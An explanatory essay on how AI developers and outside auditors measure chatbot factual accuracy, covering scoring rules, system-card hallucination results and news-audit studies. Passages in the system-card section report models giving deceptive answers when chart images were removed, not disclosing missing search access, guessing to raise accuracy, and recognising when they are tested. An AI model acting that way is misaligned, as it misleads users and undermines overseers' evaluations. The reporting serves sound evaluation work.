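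One of those statements was Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection. He had received one award, for donating land in New York State after plans for a golf course there fell through. PolitiFact rated the boast half true, while the *Post* gave it four Pinocchios, its worst rating. The outlets could both have had the facts right, since they differed over how much credit to give a claim of several awards when he had received one.

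Ratings in the middle of the scale are harder to agree on. One good record is enough to refute a plainly false statement, and two competent checkers will usually find the same one. A borderline statement is partly right, and no record shows how much the right part should count. The scale also adds to the disagreement, because a second checker can depart from the worst rating in only one direction but from a middle rating in two.

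Broad political questions are even harder to check. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser in which three American fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Of the three, only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

### Whether readers end up better informed

In experiments, fact-checks usually reduce belief in false claims. The political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for their 2021 paper *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*. Reading a fact-check reduced belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the misinformation without a fact-check raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

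Graves and Amazeen reach a similar conclusion from earlier experiments, but add that people resist corrections that conflict with their political loyalties. More importantly, the results may not carry over to ordinary life, because participants read a fact-check that a researcher puts in front of them, while other people have to come across it or look for it. Corrections also tend to work less well after a long delay, and waiting for a rumour to spread before checking it adds some delay.

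## How an AI developer checks factual accuracy before release

A developer's review of an unreleased model begins with a set of questions, because there are no statements to check until the model produces some. PolitiFact, by contrast, starts with something a politician has already said. The developer runs the model on the questions, splits the answers into claims, has a grader check the claims, and turns the verdicts into scores. It then publishes some of the scores in a system card and decides whether to release the model.

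### Choosing the questions

Short questions with a single known answer are the easiest to grade, because the grader only has to compare the model's answer with a stored one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results on SimpleQA, a varied set of such questions. But people also ask chatbots for explanations several paragraphs long, and a model that gets many names and dates right may still make factual errors in these longer answers.

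Two public sets of prompts test longer answers. The FActScore prompts request biographies of notable people. The LongFact prompts, which a language model wrote, request detailed accounts of particular things, such as a place, or of broad concepts. No stored answer could list every true claim a biography might contain, so the grader has to look up each claim.

A developer can also give the model a document, such as a lease, and ask a question that the document answers. The grader then checks only whether the document supports the answer, so even a true statement fails if it isn't in the document. A magazine's checker does something similar when comparing a draft with the writer's notes. Neither check catches errors in the document or the notes themselves.

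Prompts taken from real conversations, or written to imitate them, are the most useful for predicting errors after release. Their answers are also the hardest to grade, because users ask vague questions, mix fact with opinion, and want to know things that no website covers.

The same model can be more or less accurate depending on how it is run. OpenAI ran GPT-5's long-answer tests with and without web browsing, because ChatGPT browses by default while many programmers use the model through the API with no search tool. A year later, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's lead over its predecessor was especially large at the fastest settings, where the model reasons very little before answering.

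### Turning answers into scores

Suppose a model writes: "The Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. Construction began in 1957, and Queen Elizabeth II opened the building in October 1973." A grader might find five claims here: that Utzon was the architect, that he was Danish, that construction began in 1957, that the Queen opened the building, and that she did so in October 1973. All but the third are true. Utzon won the design competition in 1957, but construction began in 1959.

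For the long-answer tests, OpenAI used an earlier model, o3, to list every factual claim in an answer that was relevant to the question. A copy of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the whole answer, and used web search to mark each claim true, false or unsure. By this measure gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. o3 was grading its own answers as well as its successor's. If it favoured its own, GPT-5's real lead was larger than reported.

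How a grader splits an answer into claims affects the score. If the grader counts "the Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House" as one claim, the example has four claims and an error rate of 25 per cent, but counting it as two brings the total to five and the rate down to 20 per cent.

Developers summarise the verdicts with several measures, which can give very different impressions of the same test. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions. The model abstains on 10 and makes five claims in each of its 90 answers. Of those 450 claims, 18 are wrong, spread across 12 answers.

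| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all questions answered correctly | 78% |
| Claim-level error rate | Share of checked claims that are wrong | 4% |
| Answer-level error rate | Share of answers with at least one wrong claim | 13% |
| Abstention rate | Share of questions the model declines or says it cannot answer | 10% |

In the accuracy figure, an answer counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong. The answer-level rate would be 12 per cent if the developer counted abstentions as answers.

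### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

An abstention and a wrong answer have the same effect on accuracy, since neither adds to the number of correct answers. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right on each of 1,000 difficult questions. It would score zero if it abstained on all of them, but by guessing it would get about 100 right while giving users about 900 false answers. A developer that selects models by accuracy will therefore tend to select models that guess.

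Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a scoring rule that removes this incentive. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*, between 0 and 1, and tells the model what it is. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

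*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75, and 9 points when it is 0.9. Setting *t* to 0 removes the penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

The SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 card show how much the scoring rule can matter. The card gives the shares of right and wrong answers without web access, and the rest must be abstentions. The last two columns show the scores calculated from these shares under the rule, in points per 100 questions.

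| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 | −65 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The large gpt-5-thinking is well ahead at *t* = 0.5, but gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains on half the questions, overtakes it when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.4 points. At *t* = 0.75, a model that never answered anything would score higher than all four.

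These scores are a little unfair because the models were answering an ordinary test. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold, and a model told the penalty might have abstained more often. The rule also doesn't settle how cautious a model should be. Someone asking about a drug dose would probably want a higher threshold than someone trying to remember the name of a film, so a developer has to pick one threshold or report scores at several.

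Kalai and colleagues also argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks, on which developers compete, give no credit for abstaining. They seem right about the incentives, since a company could report a good abstention rate in a system card and still train its models mainly to rank higher on accuracy leaderboards.

### OpenAI's test on ordinary questions

The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, also describes a test on prompts chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web, and so could the model that graded them. OpenAI published these results:

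| Model | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The claim-level error column includes minor errors, while the answer-level column counts only answers with at least one major error. Answers from gpt-5-thinking contained about seven and a half claims on average. If its errors had fallen on claims at random, about 29 per cent of its answers would have contained at least one. Only 4.8 per cent contained a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor, or many must have been concentrated in a few answers.

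The last column shows correct claims per answer, because a model can make fewer errors simply by saying less. gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, made fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. That may explain part of its improvement at the answer level. It less easily explains the fall in the claim-level error rate, unless the model mainly left out low-confidence claims, which users might welcome.

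To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with it on 75 per cent of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader had usually caught an error that the person had missed, which gave the company confidence in using it.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covered only claims the grader had picked out, so it could not show whether the grader had missed others. Disagreement over a quarter of the claims is also large compared with an error rate of 4.5 per cent. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate in the table because the same grader judged them all. A single rate can be adjusted only if the tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake.

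### People and models as graders

OpenAI's finding that the model often beat the people is plausible, given a larger comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from a realistic sample of answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated those labels as the truth.

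Their AI rater worked much like OpenAI's grader. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and rated each claim and then the sentence. It did this 50 times for every sentence and used the most common rating. The share of attempts that gave that rating served as a measure of confidence.

The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The AI rater matched the reference label on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and the human raters matched it on 75.1 per cent. Taking a majority vote among the several people who rated each sentence raised the human figure to 80.6 per cent.

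The people were better on the sentences the AI rater was unsure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, the AI rater was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues then gave the raters help from the AI. When the raters saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only the search results and the evidence it had selected, the combined system's accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that included the AI's opinion made their ratings worse.

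A magazine's fact-checker faces the same danger when the writer tells them what to conclude from the notes, as happened with Claas Relotius at *Der Spiegel*.

The study doesn't show that a model checks facts better than a professional, because the researchers selected participants for general competence without testing their ability to verify facts. The reference labels used to score the AI came from more careful people. The researchers also counted sentences as inaccurate if they were unsupported, disputed or needed no source, so a grader could lose marks over a sentence with no false statement. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a developer should replace its AI graders with quickly recruited volunteers. People are more useful for checking claims on which the AI grader reaches different verdicts on repeated attempts.

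### What the 2026 system cards include

OpenAI's tests varied a good deal between releases in 2026. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had a single test in its section on hallucinations, using user-flagged conversations like those in the later Astra test. The largest new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had reported.

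In August OpenAI released new versions of Sol and the smaller Luna for ChatGPT, with a broader set of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers three sets of prompts: user-flagged conversations, conversations heavy in factual questions, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access graded the answers, and OpenAI reports error rates both by claim and by answer. Sol's error rates were roughly 60 per cent lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60 per cent lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30 per cent lower on the other two sets.

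For the September GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI returned to testing only on user-flagged conversations and found "substantially fewer factual errors" than with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is also the only test listed under hallucinations in the two October documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

| Release | Conversations tested for factual errors | Improvement stated |
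|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | User-flagged | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | User-flagged, fact-heavy, high-stakes | About 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | User-flagged | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

In all three cases, the text describes an improvement but gives the actual rates only in a chart. A 60 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and someone deciding whether to trust a medical answer needs to know which.

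Tests on user-flagged conversations also tend to favor a new model over older ones. The conversations are included because an older model got them wrong, so a new model with the same overall error rate but different weak points would score better than its predecessors. Political fact-checkers' scorecards have a similar selection problem. The test is still good for checking whether a known error has gone away. Counting repeats of the reported error separately is sensible, since a model can avoid that error and make a new one in the same answer.

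None of these three hallucination sections gives an abstention rate, so a reader can't tell from the text how much of the improvement came from greater knowledge and how much from declining to answer or making fewer claims.

Anthropic's card for its September models reports abstentions on questions that the models had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers than Mythos 5 but also more wrong ones, and accuracy alone would not show the increase in wrong answers. A net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones is equivalent to the rule of Kalai and colleagues with *t* set to 0.5. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that card separates factual hallucinations from "input hallucinations" and includes tests of whether the model accepts false premises or gives way under pressure. Readers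 cannot rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by comparing the cards, because Anthropic's memory questions are too different from OpenAI's flagged conversations.

Some relevant tests appear in other parts of a card. The deception section of the GPT-5 card describes a test in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. The older o3 gave deceptive responses in 87 per cent of cases, against 9 per cent for gpt-5-thinking. For Astra, OpenAI set tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra failed to mention it 1.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.8 per cent. These tests measure candour more than knowledge, but users will trust an answer's facts more if they believe it rests on a search.

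The health tests in the same cards are also relevant to factual reliability, though they measure more than accuracy. HealthBench Professional grades answers to clinicians' questions against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI corrects for this by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7 out of 100. Sol's adjusted score was 60.5. OpenAI revised Astra's health results on 22 September, nearly three weeks after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the original tests.

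### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI can use a method it calls deployment simulation to estimate, before release, how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The July card for GPT-5.6 describes the method.

OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, so common kinds of conversation appeared more often than rare ones. It excluded conversations with images or other media and those from users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve models. For each conversation, it removed the last reply, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and used another model to label the new reply. The share of new replies with a given fault is a forecast of how often that fault will occur after release.

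In the card, OpenAI mainly uses forecasts for content that its rules disallow. It forecast, for instance, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. A conventional test of difficult prompts could show that Sol was worse than GPT-5.5 in this respect, but not how rare the problem would be.

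OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. For disallowed content, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release because it had since changed the method.

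The new model writes only the last reply, so everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model. If GPT-5.6 would have made a mistake in the second reply that misled the user, the simulation misses it. People may also ask a new model different questions once they learn what it can do.

The July card extends the method towards factual error. OpenAI's separate set of forecasts about misbehaviour included categories for fabricated facts and for concealed uncertainty (the model hiding its doubts from the user). It forecast a 10 per cent fall in concealed uncertainty compared with GPT-5.5. OpenAI was not very worried about the categories where it forecast an increase, noting that the overall rate of fabricated facts was very low and that the model labelling them was less precise than for other categories. The typical error in this set of simulations was larger, at a factor of 1.5.

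These forecasts cover misbehaviour, which OpenAI judged partly from the model's written reasoning, so they don't give an error rate for facts. A model that sincerely says construction of the Sydney Opera House began in 1957 has made a factual error without fabricating anything or concealing doubt. To forecast such errors, OpenAI would have to split the replayed answers into claims and check them on the web.

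OpenAI could forecast factual errors in ordinary use directly by running a grader with web access on a random sample of replayed conversations. It has already done most of this separately. Its 2025 test used such a grader on prompts that resembled real use, and the fact-heavy set in August 2026 came from a similar source, though OpenAI chose it to be difficult. The GPT-5.6 card contains no such forecast, which would take more work than labelling harassment because the grader would need to search for evidence on every claim.

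Real conversations may have another advantage, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether a bad result can stop a release

At a magazine, the checker reports the claims that fail, and the editor decides what to do about them. For a similar process, an AI developer would need a standard that a model could fail and someone able to act on the failure.

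OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for some dangers. On TroubleshootingBench, one of its tests of biological knowledge, the threshold for "High" capability is 36.4 per cent, and OpenAI recorded 45.3 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches such a threshold, but it treats the model as more dangerous and adds safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose position is roughly that of a magazine's fact-checking department, then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient for a launch.

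The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards compare each model with an older one but set no error rate that would count as too high. A magazine using this standard would approve an article because it had fewer mistakes than last month's. The practice makes some sense for a developer, because people will keep using the old model if the new one isn't released, and a model that makes fewer errors is better for them. But the comparison doesn't establish whether either model is accurate enough for medical or legal questions.

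OpenAI may release a model despite a bad test result. In a different test in August, it ran simulated conversations about self-harm, and the share of replies that complied with its policy fell from 96.7 per cent with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in a trial with real users. It said that it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed. The decision to release it may have been reasonable, since the simulated conversations were deliberately hard.

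Developers can require a model to pass a test before it is deployed. Before allowing staff to use Astra widely as a coding agent, OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model had to pass first. It also paused internal work that didn't comply with its new safeguards. These rules addressed the risk that the model might act against instructions, but OpenAI could make a factual test blocking in the same way by choosing a set of questions, a grader and a maximum error rate in advance.

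Developers may already hold back models that fail factual tests without anyone outside knowing. They publish a system card when they release a model, so a version that failed badly and went back for more training would normally not have one. Magazines don't publicize the articles they drop after checking either.

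## How outsiders audit the answers of released AI systems

Once a company has released a chatbot, anyone can test it. An auditor chooses questions, puts them to the chatbot, saves and dates the answers, grades them against a written standard, asks the company for its response, and publishes the results. Like a developer testing a model before release, the auditor has to prompt the chatbot to produce the statements to be checked, so the results depend partly on what the auditor asks and how.

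### Four audits and their results

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search-based chatbot Perplexity. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45 per cent of the 2,709 graded answers to questions that all the broadcasters asked had at least one significant issue, broadly one that could mislead a reader. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 per cent of these answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20 per cent.

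Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

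The American broadcaster NPR, which had also taken part in the EBU study, tested how chatbots handled false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. It worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) in London built CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions about British government services, each with an expected answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500. The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, where 1 means an answer matches the official information.

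| | EBU and BBC | Full Fact | NPR and NewsGuard | CitizenQuery-UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30, from audience searches | 22, on facts and civic topics | 30, on 15 false stories | 7,355, generated from government web pages |
| Systems | 4 chatbots | Several chatbots | 6 chatbots, plus search engines | 11 models |
| Repetition | Once per broadcaster and language | Daily for ten weeks | Once | Once per set-up |
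| Grader | 271 journalists | Fact-checkers and data scientists | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | An AI model |

### Choosing the questions

The EBU wanted to know how often chatbots get ordinary news questions wrong. It took popular search queries from the BBC's audience, added data of its own, and kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published material a chatbot could use. It did not choose questions for their difficulty or to trick the chatbots. Typical questions were "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

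Even among ordinary questions, the results depend heavily on which ones the auditor picks. Leaving sourcing problems aside, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The six questions with the most problems averaged about 44 per cent and the six with the fewest about 15 per cent, so the choice of questions alone could have roughly tripled the rate for the same chatbots.

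The EBU's choice of questions probably made the test slightly easier for the chatbots. To coordinate 22 broadcasters, the EBU had to fix the questions early, so few were about stories that were still developing when the journalists asked them. It also chose widely covered subjects, which ensured that reliable articles existed. A question about a local court case that only one newspaper had covered would have been harder.

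NPR and NewsGuard started with false claims already in circulation, much as a political fact-checker does. For each of 15 stories, they wrote a neutral question about whether something had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected that premise.

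Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the failure rate of about a quarter as Gemini's or ChatGPT's general error rate, but it is a weaker objection to the test itself, which measured whether propaganda gets through to people who ask about it. Someone who has just seen a false story may well ask a question that assumes it is true. New rumours are also hard for AI tools even when the question contains no trick wording. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

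The ODI wanted to cover everything on gov.uk, the British government's website. It collected 2,781 pages and had an AI model, Qwen 2.5, write nine question-and-answer pairs for each. The researchers based the style of the questions on requests for advice in online forums, mainly Reddit, to make them sound natural. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and the researchers revised the instructions to the model.

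This method finds weak spots that 30 popular questions would miss, but it gives every page equal weight. A page that few people need contributes as many questions as one that millions use, so the average score doesn't show how often the public gets a bad answer. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* criticises evaluations that cover only one country or rely on synthetic tests. Covering one country matters less for CitizenQuery-UK, since a British department deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know how it answers questions about British services. The criticism of synthetic tests is harder to answer without a record of what people ask.

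A model's answers can also vary with the language of the question. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. NPR ran its own test only in English, so the results may not hold for people who ask in Russian, Chinese or Persian.

### App or API

The app and the API can give different answers even when both use the same model. The app includes the company's instructions and search tool, and may also use the person's location or earlier conversations. A programmer using the API decides on all of these. The programmer can also usually choose the model version and often set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. A free app may offer none of these choices.

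The EBU used free apps with default settings to reproduce the most common experience. This made it harder to say which model produced a given answer. The testers knew that free ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, but they could not choose a model in Copilot or Perplexity, and the report identifies those models only as the default.

The EBU's test also differed from ordinary use in two ways. Many broadcasters normally block chatbots from reading their websites but removed the blocks for the test, which should have improved the answers. The testers also began each prompt with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the chatbots treated their journalism. Few people would write that, and the instruction may have caused some of the sourcing problems. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical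 Radio France segment and linked to an unrelated video from *The Telegraph*. Without the instruction, it might have chosen an ordinary news report.

Majithia and colleagues used APIs to give every model the same settings. They set the temperature to zero, which makes answers more repeatable, and limited the length of answers. The models had no web search, which the researchers list as an extension for future work. A model's low score on tax questions therefore doesn't show that the same company's app would give the wrong rate, because the app might look it up.

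Changing only the instructions can change how models rank. The ODI ran one version of its test with basic instructions and another that added three sample questions and answers. Without the samples, Meta's small Llama 3.1 model scored almost 0.10 higher than Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but with them it scored slightly lower.

The main objection to API tests is that most people never use an API. Testing the app is better for advising the public about a product, while testing the API is better for comparing models under equal conditions. An auditor could also put a sample of the questions through both and publish any differences in the results.

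Web search does not always make an answer more accurate, because it can find propaganda sites as well as current facts such as today's tax rate. NPR noticed that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or those stories may have had little reliable coverage. Search can also make a chatbot more likely to answer. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live search.

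### Asking more than once

A chatbot's answers usually depend partly on chance, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 of 100 questions wrong when an auditor asks each question once. The first always fails on the same ten, while the second has a 10 per cent chance of failing on any question each time it is asked. If the auditor asks every question ten times, the first will still fail on only those ten, but the second will fail at least once on about 65.

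People can learn to avoid the first chatbot on its weak subjects, but asking it the same question again won't expose a mistake. Asking the second chatbot again usually will, because its two answers will differ.

Consistency can be hard even on easy questions. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has almost a one in ten chance of making at least one mistake if asked the same question 100 times. Google DeepMind's test, Humanity's First Exam, measures how many easy questions a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a competitor's model got the top score, 92.4 per cent.

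Full Fact's daily questions serve a similar purpose. Over ten weeks, each chatbot answers each question about 70 times. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a trade-press article, puts the number of models at five, which would mean around 7,700 answers. That is plenty for measuring consistency on those questions, but not for judging how the models would do on the thousands of civic questions that Full Fact didn't ask.

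An answer can change over ten weeks by chance, or because the company updated the model, new articles appeared in its searches, or the facts themselves changed. An auditor can estimate how much of the variation is due to chance by also asking each question several times on the same day.

NPR and NewsGuard asked each of six chatbots each question once, which gave them 180 answers. Those answers are a reasonable basis for an average across the chatbots, but one wrong answer is much weaker evidence that a particular chatbot fails on a particular story, since a second attempt might have succeeded.

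### Dating the answers

An auditor has to record when each answer appeared and judge it by what was true then. The EBU's testers collected their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, opened a new conversation for each question, and saved the text and links. The journalists then graded each answer by the facts on its date, so later news could not lower a chatbot's score.

The ODI's test has the opposite problem, because its expected answers reflect gov.uk on the day the researchers copied it. If a benefit rises the following April, a model that gives the new rate won't match the stored answer, but a model with older information will. Majithia and colleagues expect the test to go out of date almost immediately and plan to update it regularly.

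Results for chatbots also go out of date quickly. By the time the EBU published its report in October 2025, free ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5.

### Grading against a written standard

The EBU's journalists rated each answer without knowing which chatbot had written it. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a point of view that the source doesn't contain. On each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. A minor inaccuracy that would not materially mislead a reader counted as "some issues". Significant issues appeared in 45 per cent of answers, and 81 per cent had issues of either kind.

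Project teams at the broadcasters reviewed every significant issue to check that the evidence supported it. This review could remove false alarms but was less likely to find errors that the first journalist had missed, so if anything, it should have made the 45 per cent figure too low.

The headline figure combines very different faults. The EBU published its counts for each chatbot, so the rate for factual accuracy can be separated from the rest:

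| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

The last column excludes inaccurate quotations, which the EBU graded separately and included in its overall accuracy figure of 20 per cent. Gemini had by far the most answers with significant issues but the fewest with significant factual errors. Its main fault was sourcing, a category that included answers with no direct link to a source. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with significant issues would fall from 45 per cent to about 34 per cent. Gemini's low rate of factual errors may be partly due to length, since the Belgian broadcaster RTBF found its answers generally more concise, and shorter answers have less room for mistakes.

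Forum AI's 2026 study is an even clearer example of how combining criteria raises the reported failure rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error.

NPR used a narrower standard and judged only the main point of each answer. It checked whether the beginning was correct or challenged the false premise, whether the answer accurately analysed the premise or sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that passed all three checks counted as a debunk, and one that failed all three was a complete failure. Answers that passed only some of the checks were classed as muddled and also counted as failures.

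Meta AI gave a muddled answer when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The answer attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. The sixth paragraph of the answer included a caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. Google argued that many of the "failed" answers in the study gave useful context and links. NPR was right not to count this answer as a success, because many readers would stop before reaching the caveat, although a late caveat is better than none.

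When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures to challenge the false story. A search failed if every relevant result on the first page uncritically repeated the falsehood. This standard is generous to search engines, since one accurate link anywhere on the page is enough to pass, but the chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time.

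### What an AI grader can do

Grading by hand is slow. Some of the EBU's journalists reported spending several hours on one answer. The ODI could not have graded thousands of answers from each model by hand, so it used Llama 3.1, the small model mentioned above, to split each answer into claims and compare them with the expected answer.

Suppose the expected answer contains eight facts and a chatbot makes 12 claims, nine of which the expected answer supports. The chatbot's precision is 9/12, or 0.75. Its recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, would be 9/8, but the formula caps it at 1. The final score is

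2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86.

The three unsupported claims may be true. The grader marks them as unsupported because they are not in the expected answer, so it penalises a chatbot for adding correct information from elsewhere. Majithia and colleagues accept this because they regard gov.uk as the sole authority on government services and want concise answers.

Their results raise doubts about how strictly the grader applied the standard. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained, on average, almost 17 more claims than the expected answers, which were about 500 characters long. Yet its median score was 0.92, so the grader must have accepted at least 86 per cent of the claims in a typical answer. Either Claude's answers were very repetitive or the grader was lenient. The researchers checked 100 outputs from different stages of the process by hand and found only minor differences between the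 grader's judgements of support and people's. A larger check that focused on the longest answers would be more convincing.

The gap between average and median scores is probably more informative than the ranking. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, so most of its answers matched the official information closely while some scored very badly. Someone who had received several good answers about benefits would have no warning that the next might be bad.

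### When a chatbot declines to answer

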